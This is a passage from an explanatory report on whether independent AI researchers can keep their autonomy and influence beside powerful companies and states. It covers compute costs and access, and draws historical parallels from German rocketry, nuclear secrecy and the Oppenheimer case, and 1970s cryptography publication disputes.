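# Can independent AI researchers stay autonomous among powerful companies and states?

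## What independence and influence mean for an AI researcher

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers design, build and study computer systems that carry out tasks such as writing, programming and mathematical proof. The most capable AI models at any given time, known as frontier models, come from a few companies, mainly in the United States and China, and governments have begun to decide who may build, buy and use them. Most people who publish on AI work elsewhere. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers about 6,500 papers from 2022 to 2024 on foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build, and credits each paper to its senior author's institution. Universities accounted for 4,851 of them, companies for 1,425, and hospitals, independent researchers and others for 239. Whether people outside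 the leading companies can decide what to work on is a separate question from whether their work affects how AI develops.

In this report, an independent researcher is a person or small organisation that does AI research and is not owned, employed or directed by a leading AI company or a state. The simplest case is someone working alone with a rented chip. University groups also count, even where taxpayers fund the salaries, as long as the researchers rather than a ministry choose the projects. So do nonprofit laboratories, volunteer collectives, and small companies that no leading developer controls. Outside evaluators, which test a developer's models without being part of that developer, also count, though their work brings them closer to the large companies than the others.

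### Autonomy and influence

Autonomy is the power to choose what to study, build and publish, and to refuse a sponsor's or a government's demands. A group whose sponsor has never made a demand may feel free without knowing whether it could refuse one. Influence is the degree to which others adopt a group's work or have to respond to it.

An AI researcher or group can have autonomy or influence without having both. For example, a retired engineer in Lisbon might spend ten years on an unusual learning algorithm, pay for everything from a pension and post each result online. Nobody could tell the engineer to stop, but the work would have no influence if nobody read it. A twelve-person company in Toronto might have influence because every large AI developer runs its test for dangerous medical advice before releasing a model, and regulators quote the scores. But the company would have little autonomy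 if one developer provided four-fifths of its income under a contract that let the developer approve new projects and hold back findings.

The Toronto company is also well on the way to absorption, which happens when a group loses its independence because a company or state hires its people, buys it or becomes its main sponsor. Absorption does not always reduce a group's influence. A small team that joins a large developer may get a thousand times the computing power and see its ideas reach millions of users, which is one reason people accept such offers.

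### What a group needs from others

AI researchers depend on outsiders for computing power, money, access to strong models and legal permission.

Computing power, or compute, is the processing used to train and run a model, and researchers measure it in arithmetic operations or chip-hours. They usually compare chips with Nvidia's H100. The research group Epoch AI converts other chips into H100-equivalents using their peak number of 8-bit operations per second, so one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3. Most users rent compute from smaller cloud firms or from hyperscalers, the few companies (including Google, Microsoft and Amazon) that own very large data centres and most of the world's AI chips. Even OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute.

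When chips are scarce, the companies that rent them out set the terms. *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), by the chip-market research firm SemiAnalysis, describes rental companies in early 2026 asking for larger prepayments and longer contracts and choosing among customers. Half the providers the firm approached for 64 H100-generation chips had sold out completely. Some large providers had stopped renting out single servers, which are about all a small group can afford.

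Public supercomputers are an alternative, but access to them depends on the operator's priorities rather than on price. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre moved machines between scientific communities so that Apertus, a language model from Swiss public universities, could meet its release deadline. Researchers who rely on such an operator can also lose machines this way.

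AI researchers need money for chips and salaries. Among the 998 papers for which Hao and colleagues could identify the type of funder, about 85% had government money, 29% had company money and 10% had foundation money, with some drawing on several. Most papers named no funder, so these figures are incomplete. A funder can pick the topics, attach conditions to publication or decline to renew a grant. Declining to renew requires no contract clause, and a group that fears losing its grant may change its plans before anyone asks it to.

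Developers control access to their strong models. A researcher who wants to study a frontier model usually sends it text over the internet and gets text back. The developer can raise the price, refuse a customer, forbid certain experiments or retire the model halfway through a study. It can also decide not to release the model at all. Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* that a firm may have a commercial reason to do this, since whatever it releases also helps its rivals.

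Legal permission comes from states. An export control requires a government licence before goods, software or knowledge go to foreign countries or foreign nationals. American controls have affected even chip design. Epoch AI lists Nvidia's H800 and H20 among the products that manufacturers designed to stay within the rules and sold mostly to Chinese companies. Law also affects training data. With the European Union's AI Act in mind, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, left out pages whose owners had opted out of collection by AI companies, and applied the opt-outs of January 2025 to copies of the web made years earlier. A group that dislikes a law can't look for another one, as it could with a cloud provider, so it has to move, lobby or comply.

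### What it costs to train a large model

A language model consists mainly of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. A program combines these with a stretch of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. During training, the model is shown trillions of tokens of text, and all its weights are repeatedly adjusted to reduce the error in its predictions. Running the trained model doesn't change the weights.

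Anyone who has a model's weights can run the model and alter it by training it further. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The developer can attach conditions, as Meta does with a licence and an acceptable-use policy for its Llama 3.1 models, but it cannot recall the copies. Hernández-Cano and colleagues observe that most "open" models come without their training data, and name the collective EleutherAI and the nonprofit Allen AI among the exceptions.

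A simple rule gives the compute that training takes:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the number of multiplications and additions per weight for each token, as counted in *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*. Making a prediction takes two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Learning from the error takes four more, because the program works backwards through the model's layers and does two calculations of the same size in each. One finds how the error depends on the layer's weights, and the other finds how it depends on the layer's inputs, which is used to correct the layer before it. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) also gives the rule, calling it "the common approximation". The rule leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares tokens with one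 another. By the textbook's estimate, attention adds about 6% for a model of the size considered next, reading 4,096 tokens at a time.

Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

A fair estimate is that a skilled team gets 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second from each H100. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's engineers got between 3.8 and 4.3 × 10¹⁴, roughly 40% of the chip's theoretical maximum. At the estimated rate, training takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds, or 4.4 million chip-hours. If renting a chip costs $2 an hour, that comes to roughly $9 million. A group that owns a single server with eight H100s would need about 62 years.

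Two dollars an hour was about right at the start of 2026 but is now too low. SemiAnalysis put the price of a one-year H100 contract at $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026. At the latest reading, $2.95 on 28 November (EconoTimes, *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%*, 2026), the bill is about $13 million. Customers without a negotiated contract may pay more. In mid-October, the median advertised rate was $3.53, compared with $2.74 in actual transactions (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026).

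The chip-hours are also on the low side. Two real models have almost exactly the same dimensions as the example. Meta reports 7.0 million H100-hours for Llama 3.1 70B. For the larger Apertus model, Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate 6.74 × 10²⁴ operations, 7% more than the rule gives, and about 6 million hours on chips closely related to the H100. Once failures and downtime are included, they think 90 days on 4,096 chips is realistic, or 8.8 million hours.

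| Basis | Chip-hours | Cost at $2.00 | Cost at $2.95 | Time on eight chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rule | 4.4 million | $9 million | $13 million | 62 years |
| Apertus 70B, main run only | 6 million | $12 million | $18 million | 86 years |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.0 million | $14 million | $21 million | 100 years |
| Apertus 70B, with overheads | 8.8 million | $18 million | $26 million | 126 years |

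None of these sums covers abandoned attempts, staff or data collection. Staff may be the hardest for a small group to find. Meta's engineers counted 466 interruptions in 54 days while training their largest model. Most came from faulty hardware, and a single failed chip could force a restart of the whole job. Apertus had a core team of 17 and about 70 other contributors. They and the supercomputing centre's engineers had to track down faults in the chip drivers and the operating system, and they moved 63 terabytes of training text to faster storage because the original disks could not deliver it steadily. Coles and colleagues write that when researchers at the centre checked whether websites had opted out of data collection, internet providers mistook the traffic for an attack.

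Nor would the result be a frontier model. The largest Llama 3.1 took Meta 30.8 million H100-hours, and that was in 2024.

### Research that needs few chips

Much AI research involves no such run. Proving a theorem about learning algorithms takes a mathematician and perhaps a laptop. Small experiments cost little more. Most of the work for *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) took roughly 150 hours on inexpensive cloud chips and 100 hours on an Apple computer. A later round of 81 runs used about 45 H100-hours, which cost about $130 at November's price. *The Bicameral Model* (2026), which links two language models so that they exchange information while running, took around 26,000 chip-hours, more than half of them spent trying 889 configurations on one chip each. Eight chips could do all of this computing in four and a half months.

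Open weights greatly widen the range of work a small group can do. At two bytes per weight, a 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 gigabytes, and eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory in total. So a group with eight H100s, which would need 62 years to train such a model, can run it today, study its internals, look for its failures and adapt it to a new purpose. Most published work is on this scale. Hao and colleagues found a median of four chips per accepted paper, and only 13% of the papers dealt mainly with training models from scratch. The true median may be somewhat higher, because among the papers they could compare with the first author's own account, 46% had used more chips than the paper reported.

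Small-scale work can also get noticed. In *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) examined 13,921 papers from three leading conferences on language processing. Between 2020 and 2023, the fifth of papers with the most powerful hardware had 84% to 90% of the computing capacity but only 27% to 32% of the citations. Papers in that top fifth were still more likely to be among the most cited tenth (14.5%, compared with 9.1% of the others). But adding hardware to a model that already included year, venue and topic explained less than half a percentage point more of the variation in citations. The study covered only papers that disclosed their chips, and it measured the capacity of the hardware, not the hours it ran. A more serious limit for the question of influence is that citations mostly reflect what other researchers read, so they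 are poor evidence of whether a leading developer or a government changed course.

Even research that costs little depends on others, who decide which models are available to study. Google released the weights of its language model BERT in 2018. Besiroglu and colleagues counted the papers about BERT and its close relatives at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. The number more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65, about 3% of the programme. They suggest that companies can use such releases to draw outsiders towards topics the companies care about. Nobody had told those researchers to work on BERT, and they could publish whatever they found, but Google had made BERT far cheaper to study than any model they could have trained themselves.

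## Rocketry and nuclear physics, 1927 to 1954: small groups taken over by states

Between the world wars, a group of enthusiasts in Berlin built some of the first liquid-fuelled rockets, and physicists in a few university laboratories worked out that uranium might sustain a chain reaction. By the end of 1945 the German army had fired V-2 missiles at London and Antwerp, and the United States had destroyed two Japanese cities with atomic bombs. People who call for a "Manhattan Project for AI" are thinking of the bomb. The Berlin rocket group may be a closer parallel for a small independent AI group, because most of its troubles began before the state turned against it.

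### The rocket society and the army

The Verein für Raumschiffahrt (Society for Space Travel, or VfR) formed in Breslau in July 1927. According to Winter's *Prelude to the Space Age* (1983), it had 500 members after a year and more than 1,000 soon after September 1929. Members' dues and gifts never covered the cost of the experiments. When the society stopped publishing its journal in 1929 to save money for rockets, more than 600 members left. Most lived too far from Berlin to watch a test, and the journal had been their only link with the work.

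Rudolf Nebel, a former fighter pilot who was a better salesman than engineer, kept the experiments going. In September 1930 he secured a disused munitions depot in the Berlin suburb of Reinickendorf for a token rent and named it the Raketenflugplatz, or rocket airfield. According to *Engineering Consent*, Petersen's (2005) dissertation on the German missile programme, the site ran almost entirely on favours. Unemployed electricians, draughtsmen and metalworkers worked there in exchange for free lodging, and a soup kitchen fed them. Shell gave petrol. Nebel persuaded a Siemens director to give him a stock of welding wire, then traded most of it to a welding shop for a skilled man's labour. By May 1932 the members had made 87 flights and more than 270 engine tests on stands, according to notes that Winter found among the papers of Willy Ley, the society's vice-president.

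The members chose their own projects and talked about them freely, but they depended on their neighbours' tolerance. In October 1931 a rocket came down on a police building, and the police stopped the launches. Three weeks later the police allowed launches again, but only of small rockets, on calm weekdays, before three in the afternoon.

The army had been watching since 1929. Karl Becker, who ran the ballistics and munitions section of Army Ordnance, wanted rockets as weapons. The Treaty of Versailles limited Germany's artillery but did not mention rockets. In 1930 Becker secretly authorised 5,000 marks for a rocket that Nebel and the theorist Hermann Oberth had begun as publicity for a film. The rocket never flew, Nebel talked openly about the money, and Becker broke off contact. That December the army approved its own rocket budget, which Winter puts at the equivalent of $50,000 a year.

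In the spring of 1932 Becker and two captains visited Reinickendorf in civilian clothes. They wanted to know how an engine's thrust changed over time, how much fuel it burned each second and how hot it became. The society had recorded little of this. Becker still asked Nebel to demonstrate a rocket at Kummersdorf, the army's proving ground south of Berlin, and offered 1,360 marks if it worked. Nebel took along two of his best engineers, Klaus Riedel and the 20-year-old Wernher von Braun, and did not tell the society's board.

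The rocket climbed less than half a mile and crashed about a mile away. Walter Dornberger, one of the visiting captains, later remembered the launch as happening in August, but Petersen cites an army report on it dated 23 June 1932. Its author acknowledged that the engine had worked well for many seconds but ruled out closer cooperation with Nebel, who could not keep a secret and made claims he knew were wrong.

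Winter writes that the army would pay for serious work if the engineers did it in secret on army premises, and that Nebel could not accept those terms. Petersen writes that the army dropped Nebel, which fits the June report better. Either way, the society itself made no decision, because its board did not know there was one to make.

The army did want von Braun, and offered him 300 marks a month and the chance to do his doctoral research at Kummersdorf. He started there late in 1932, before Hitler came to power. He wrote afterwards that army money had seemed the only practical way to reach space. He had a strong motive to justify himself, but the society's poor finances make his account believable.

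### Why the society ended

By then the VfR had fewer than 300 members, and Hugo Hückel, a factory owner, had stopped sending it 500 marks a month. In January 1933 Nebel found a new patron, the city of Magdeburg, and contracted to launch a person in a rocket for 25,000 marks. The engineer behind the idea hoped to prove that humanity lives on the inner surface of a hollow Earth. Nebel's team built only an unmanned prototype, and the city paid 3,200 marks. On the last launch attempt, on 29 June, the prototype left the rack almost horizontally and slid to a stop about 300 metres away.

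The board accused Nebel of fraud and expelled him, but he kept control of the test site, and several engineers stayed with him because he had work for them. The notebook of one of these engineers, Herbert Schaefer, records a final failed launch on 19 September 1933. In January 1934 the president and vice-president wrote to urge the remaining members to follow them into another society. The city of Berlin later billed Nebel 1,600 marks for water that had leaked from taps in unused buildings. He could not pay, and the city cancelled the lease.

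Memoirs make the state look more important in this quarrel than letters from the time do. Ley wrote years later that the district attorney had been afraid to act against Nebel, who wore a swastika armband. In a confidential letter of December 1933, which Winter quotes, Ley had said only that the case failed for lack of proof. He may have been careful in the letter, since the authorities were opening rocket enthusiasts' mail by the following autumn. But the debts, the Magdeburg fiasco and the split would probably have ended the society under any government.

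The Nazi state prevented any other group from taking its place. Becker had long disliked the amateurs' public tests, but under the Weimar constitution he could not stop them. Petersen writes that once Hitler had removed that obstacle, the army hired the leading experts and forced nearly all the private groups to close by the end of 1934. It denounced Nebel to the Gestapo, the secret police, for breaching secrecy. In June 1934 the police arrested him during the Night of the Long Knives purge. A well-connected friend got him out quickly, but he never again held an important place in rocketry. Friedrich Sander, a manufacturer, went to prison for "negligent treason" after selling life-saving rockets to the Italian government.

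German rocket enthusiasts could still refuse to work for the state, but refusing had consequences. In 1934 a member of the VfR's successor society told a British enthusiast that the society had turned down a government offer to fund its research if the results became state property. The society kept publishing a magazine about transport and space travel until 1937, but Winter found no sign that it ever ran an experiment. In Hanover, a young man called Albert Pullenberg kept firing home-made rockets until 1937, despite a warning from the Gestapo. Two years later he joined the army's rocket centre at Peenemünde, on the Baltic coast, where several of the old VfR engineers already worked.

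### A rocket society that no state closed

The American Rocket Society shows what might have happened to the VfR without a ban. A group of mostly science fiction writers founded it in New York in 1930 as the American Interplanetary Society. It had about 100 members when one of its officers, G. Edward Pendray, visited Reinickendorf in April 1931 and came home with the German design. The society's first rocket cost $49.40 instead of the $1,000 members had expected, because firms gave them liquid oxygen and aluminium castings, and they used a cocktail shaker as the engine's cooling jacket. In a restrained test on a New Jersey farm in November 1932, the engine produced 27 kilograms of thrust for 20 to 30 seconds.

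No government interfered with the society, which survived until it merged into a larger professional body in 1963. For its first decade it had little influence beyond enthusiasts. That changed when a member, James Wyld, developed an engine that used its fuel as a coolant before burning it. Wyld and three other members founded a company, Reaction Motors, in December 1941. The society had stayed autonomous, but its members' best idea still needed a military buyer, and the company's first customer was the US Navy. One of the company's engines later powered the Bell X-1, the first aircraft to exceed the speed of sound in level flight.

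The comparison is imperfect because the American armed forces of the early 1930s were not looking for a secret long-range missile, so nobody knows whether they would have left the society alone if they had been. A similar group called GIRD started in Moscow in 1931 under a paramilitary organisation and soon got most of its money through the army. Pay was so poor that people joked the initials stood for "group of engineers working for nothing".

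### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

In nuclear physics, the first push for secrecy came from Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled from Nazi Germany to Britain. Since 1933 he had been thinking about how to release the energy in atomic nuclei. His idea was a chain reaction, in which a nucleus struck by a neutron releases more neutrons, which strike other nuclei. If each reaction sets off two more, the number doubles every round, and after 80 rounds it reaches 2⁸⁰, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴, which is roughly the number of nuclei in half a kilogram of uranium. If each reaction sets off fewer than one more on average, the process dies out.

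Szilard patented the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in 1934 and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. The historian Spencer Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), argues that he was trying to control how others used the discovery. Katja Grace, who studied the episode for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, was less sure. According to MIRI's *New report*, which summarises her findings, Szilard may instead have wanted the military to take notice, and the patent achieved neither aim. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in the field share dangerous results only among themselves. Leading British physicists were unenthusiastic. They thought his chain reaction would not work, which was true of the versions he then had in mind, and they suspected that he wanted to make money from the patent.

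News of uranium fission, the splitting of the nucleus, reached Szilard in New York in January 1939. Whether it could sustain a chain reaction depended on how many neutrons each split released. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep such work quiet. Fermi answered "Nuts!" On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, whose group was working on the same question, to say that a cable about secrecy might follow. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot but did not mention secrecy. No cable came, and in March Joliot's group published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

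The Columbia physicists had found the same thing and sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and another Hungarian, Edward Teller, then pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi thought publication a matter of scientific morality but went along with the majority. On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a detailed plan to Paris. Laboratories would submit papers to journals as usual, to record the date of each discovery, but the journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile the authors would send manuscripts to cooperating laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark.

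The plan won more support than Szilard's earlier efforts. Two prominent British physicists promised to help and expected the main British journals to cooperate. A rival group in Washington agreed to withhold future papers. Niels Bohr doubted that a fission bomb was practical or that secrecy could work, but he drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to wait.

Joliot refused. Weart, working from the French group's papers and later interviews, gives several reasons. Joliot believed in an international community of scientists. His team did not believe that every laboratory would keep to the pact. As far as they knew, only two refugees on the fringes of Columbia were behind it, and a letter from Fermi or Bohr might have carried more weight. If others published first, the French might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power, which they considered much closer than a bomb.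 They also doubted that manuscripts circulating in four countries would stay out of German hands. And they had read an American press release that wrongly credited a Washington group with their discovery, so the secret already seemed to be out.

These reasons show how hard it is to maintain such a pact. A laboratory that stays silent while others publish loses credit and perhaps funding, so each has to trust all the others. Dated submissions protected credit if everyone joined, but they did not create trust. Szilard later suggested extra pay for young physicists, who would be giving up publications their careers depended on.

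On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government. In Germany, one group of physicists wrote to the education ministry and another to the war office. Weart concludes that the paper set off official research in both countries and perhaps in the Soviet Union, and that Szilard's plan had nearly succeeded. He may overstate how close it came. The French had already announced that fission released neutrons, and although few laboratories could count them, German physicists had every reason to try. The pact might have delayed their work by some months.

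### The censorship of 1940

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission. The United States was neutral, and its journals kept publishing fission research. Szilard and Albert Einstein had alerted President Roosevelt to the possibility of a bomb, and he had set up a committee on uranium, but it did little. When Szilard raised secrecy with the committee in April 1940, an admiral present suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

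They began to do so one paper at a time. Szilard held back his long calculation on how to build a reactor and persuaded a graduate student to withhold a thesis that was already in proof. He then asked Fermi not to publish his group's measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. The finding mattered because a reactor needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing them. Fermi lost his temper, but he kept the measurement secret after George Pegram, a senior colleague at Columbia, asked him to. In May, Louis Turner at Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element, plutonium, that would itself split. Szilard got Turner to delay the paper.

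In June two physicists at Berkeley, who had not seen the connection with fission, published the first step of the process that Turner had described. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. By then Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin was setting up a committee under the National Academy of Sciences and writing to journal editors on his own initiative. Authors would send papers on fission to his committee, which would circulate the sensitive ones privately and publish them later with their original dates. Within weeks the system covered all American work on fission. It was voluntary, and no government official took part.

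Weart shows that the more effective part of Szilard's secrecy effort came a year after Joliot's refusal, once Germany had invaded France and people had changed their minds. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed such a scheme six months earlier. MIRI, by contrast, describes the effort as having largely ended with Joliot's refusal.

It is harder to say how much the silence achieved. Later in 1940 German physicists wrongly concluded from their own measurements that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to heavy water, which contains a rare form of hydrogen, and never obtained enough of it. Weart thinks that Fermi's number could have corrected their mistake and conceivably changed the course of the war. Grace thinks that Szilard probably slowed the German project, but that this may not have mattered much because it fell far behind for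 other reasons. She also found little sign that the American programme later sped up because of the committee on uranium. Szilard was right years early about the chain reaction, the scale of the explosion and its importance in a war with Germany, and he changed what dozens of physicists published. There is much weaker evidence that he changed which country got the bomb, or when.

### Costs that only a state would pay

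Early in 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would need only a small amount of uranium-235, a rare form of uranium. Their work cost almost nothing and did more than any other to speed up the American project. They had time for it partly because officials kept recent refugees out of secret work on radar. Their memorandum led to a British committee, which at first excluded both men on security grounds. The committee's 1941 report helped to convince the American government that a bomb could be ready in time to affect the war.

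Separating the uranium-235 took far more money and people. In early 1940 the US government gave the Columbia group $6,000 for materials. The army took over the Manhattan Project in 1942 under General Leslie Groves. The project cost about $2 billion, more than 300,000 times the Columbia grant, and employed over 100,000 people at its peak.

The jump in rocketry was smaller but of the same kind. The rocket that Nebel took to Kummersdorf produced about 60 kilograms of thrust, and the V-2 produced 27 tonnes. In his 1962 talk *The German V-2*, Dornberger put the army's spending on Peenemünde at 300 million marks, or 60,000 times Becker's secret grant, and the staff there at about 17,000. He argued that no company would have spent that much on an idea with no profit in sight, and that the early inventors had all lacked a rich sponsor. As the officer who ran the programme, he had an interest in making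 the takeover look inevitable. His point about cost is sound, but it does not explain why the army also had to stop people from firing small rockets at their own expense.

The engineers who moved to the army got far better equipment but no longer had any say over what it was for. Von Braun and his colleagues had considerable influence over the design of the V-2. By Petersen's count, perhaps 20,000 prisoners died at Dora-Mittelbau, the camp complex where slave labourers built the missiles. Petersen argues that most of von Braun's group did not resist this way of producing them, and that professional ambition and daily routine at Peenemünde helped lead them to consent.

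Scientists in the Manhattan Project also had great influence over technical questions but much less over the use of the bomb. Groves wanted Szilard interned as an enemy alien, but the secretary of war refused. In July 1945 about 70 scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory signed Szilard's petition asking President Truman not to use atomic bombs on Japan unless the Japanese had first seen the terms of surrender and rejected them. The petition went through official channels and did not reach Truman before the bombing of Hiroshima. Four senior scientists, among them Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer, director of the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, did have access to the officials considering the matter. They told these officials they saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use. It is hard to credit even these four with much influence, since their advice agreed with what the government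 already planned. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left Los Alamos in late 1944 after learning that Germany had no serious bomb programme. Leaving preserved his autonomy but had no visible effect on the project.

The scientists had more influence once they could speak in public. In late 1945 the War Department backed a bill that would have given military officers a large role in running atomic energy. Szilard and hundreds of other scientists lobbied Congress and the press against it, and the law that passed in 1946 put a civilian commission in charge.

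### Secrecy by law

The same law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, made secrecy far stricter than Breit's committee had. It created a category called restricted data, which covered the manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of fissionable material and the use of that material for power. Anything in the category was secret from the moment it existed, without an official having to classify it, unless the Atomic Energy Commission released it. Lawyers later called such information "born secret". The definition had no exception for ideas that a private person had worked out without government money or documents. It was a crime to share such ideas with reason to believe that this would harm the United States or help a foreign nation, and the penalties could include death if the person intended harm.

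The government also took ownership of all fissionable material and nearly every plant that could produce it. An independent physicist could not legally do the main experiments, and risked prosecution for publishing certain calculations. From 1954 Congress let private companies run reactors under licence, but it kept the rule on restricted data. Nobody knows whether that rule would survive a full free-speech challenge under the Constitution. In 1979 a judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, though its author had relied on unclassified sources and interviews. The government dropped the case when a newspaper published similar material, so no higher court ruled on it. By then, officials were trying to apply similar controls to cryptography research.

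Secrecy on this scale requires someone to decide who may know the secrets. The German army decided case by case. It hired the engineer Arthur Rudolph on condition that he leave the Nazi party's paramilitary force, the SA, and it shut Nebel out because he talked. The United States government used security clearances, which it could withdraw. A scientist in a largely secret field who lost this clearance also lost colleagues, data and any part in decisions.

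Oppenheimer's case shows how much scientists depended on the government's goodwill. In 1943 army security officers objected to his left-wing friends and relatives, but Groves ordered them to clear him because the project could not do without him. After the war he chaired the Atomic Energy Commission's main advisory committee, which in 1949 recommended against a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. Truman overruled it a few months later. In December 1953, after a former congressional aide accused Oppenheimer of being a Soviet agent, President Eisenhower ordered officials to cut him off from secret information. A hearing in the spring of 1954 examined his advice on the hydrogen bomb and his old associations, most of which the army had known about in 1943. A three-member board found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The commission upheld the decision by four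 votes to one on 29 June, a day before his consulting contract was due to run out.

Oppenheimer kept his post as director of the Institute for Advanced Study, where he could write, lecture and study whatever physics he liked, but he never advised the government on nuclear weapons again. In 2022, 55 years after his death, the US energy secretary annulled the decision, saying the commission had broken its own rules.

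## Cryptography and internet protocols, 1975 to 2000: research that stayed open

In 1975 most advanced work on cryptography, the making and breaking of codes, was secret. In the United States nearly all of it belonged to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign governments' communications and protects American ones. When university researchers began to publish their methods, the agency hoped for legal powers like those the Atomic Energy Act had created for nuclear physics. It never got them, and the research stayed public. But for another twenty years, export rules kept strong encryption out of most products people bought.

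### Public-key cryptography

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, a number used both to scramble and to unscramble them. In November 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University described a way to avoid this. Each person has two keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key will decrypt it. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found a practical method, now called RSA. It relies on large prime numbers being easy to multiply but extremely hard to recover from their product. A toy version uses the primes 3 and 11, whose product is 33. The public key is 33 and the exponent 3, and the private exponent is 7. To send the number 4, the sender computes 4³ = 64, divides by 33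 and sends the remainder, 31. The receiver computes 31⁷, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4. The 7 works because 3 × 7 is one more than 20, which is (3 − 1) × (11 − 1). Anyone who can split 33 into 3 and 11 can therefore find the 7, but in 1977 nobody could do the same with primes a hundred digits long.

Mathematicians at GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, had discovered public-key cryptography a few years earlier. GCHQ kept their work secret until 1997, so civilians learned the method from universities.

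### The Meyer letter

In July 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's papers, received a letter from a member named Joseph Meyer, warning that weapons export rules covered encryption and that the institute and its authors might face prosecution. Meyer gave only his home address, but journalists at *Science* soon found that he worked for the NSA. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) records that the agency's new director, Admiral Bobby Inman, denied it was behind the letter, citing a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own. The NSA's internal history, since declassified, also says he acted on his own, but adds that he had been urging this use of the export rules inside the agency, where it was one of several options under discussion.

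Hellman had earlier asked NSA staff which subjects he should avoid, but they would not tell him. He now consulted Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, who found that neither the rules on classified information nor the Atomic Energy Act stopped anyone from publishing unclassified work on codes (Corrigan-Gibbs, 2014, in Stanford's alumni magazine). The arms export law might apply if a court counted a conference talk as an export, but such a prosecution might not survive a free-speech challenge. Schwartz thought Hellman could legally go ahead and said Stanford would defend him if necessary, but warned that it could not go to jail for him.

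The conference session was at Cornell University three days later, on 10 October. Two of Hellman's students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, were due to present papers. Schwartz advised them not to, because Stanford would find it harder to justify paying a student's legal bills and a long court case would do more harm to someone without a permanent job. The students wanted to speak anyway, but changed their minds after talking to their families. Hellman gave their talks while they stood on the stage, and the government took no action.

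Hellman's tenure and his university's lawyer made it much easier for him to take the risk than for his students. He later told Corrigan-Gibbs that he regretted letting his ego lead him to the choice, which he realised while watching a documentary in which Manhattan Project scientists explained why they had kept working after Germany's defeat. On reflection, he would still have done most of the same things.

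### Secrecy orders and grants

The government had a stronger legal basis for imposing secrecy when a researcher applied for a patent. In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee, through an affiliated foundation, filed an application for an encryption device designed by George Davida, a computer scientist there. Six months later the Patent Office forbade Davida to disclose the device's principles to anyone except federal agents. Disobeying could mean two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. According to Wallerstein, the office gave no reason or end date for the order and did not say whether Davida could appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler they planned to sell. After protests and wide press coverage, the government withdrew Davida's order in June 1978 and the engineers' in October.

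In 1977 the National Science Foundation (NSF), a government funder of basic research, agreed to send cryptography grant proposals to the NSA for comment. The NSF kept the final decision and would not accept an objection without reasons. By then the NSF and the Office of Naval Research had already helped to pay for RSA. The NSA had reviewed Rivest's proposal and let it through. Corrigan-Gibbs, citing the agency's history, reports that it did so because the wording was too general for anyone to spot the threat.

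In the summer of 1980 Inman objected to new proposals from Adleman and Rivest, writing that publishing the probable results would seriously harm national security. He suggested that both men ask the NSA for money instead. Adleman, who feared that the agency would classify his work, protested. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) notes that people disagree about how much this was a power struggle between the two agencies. The White House eventually decided that both agencies would fund cryptography.

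Adleman got his NSF grant in December 1980, on the new condition that he report any result that might need classification and withhold it for up to sixty days while officials reviewed it. MIT, where Rivest worked, refused to accept that wording. It already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment, and saw no need for a further requirement. MIT negotiated the terms of Rivest's grant, which he received in September 1981. He kept control of his project, but the process took more than a year and depended on his university's willingness to argue.

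### The voluntary review scheme

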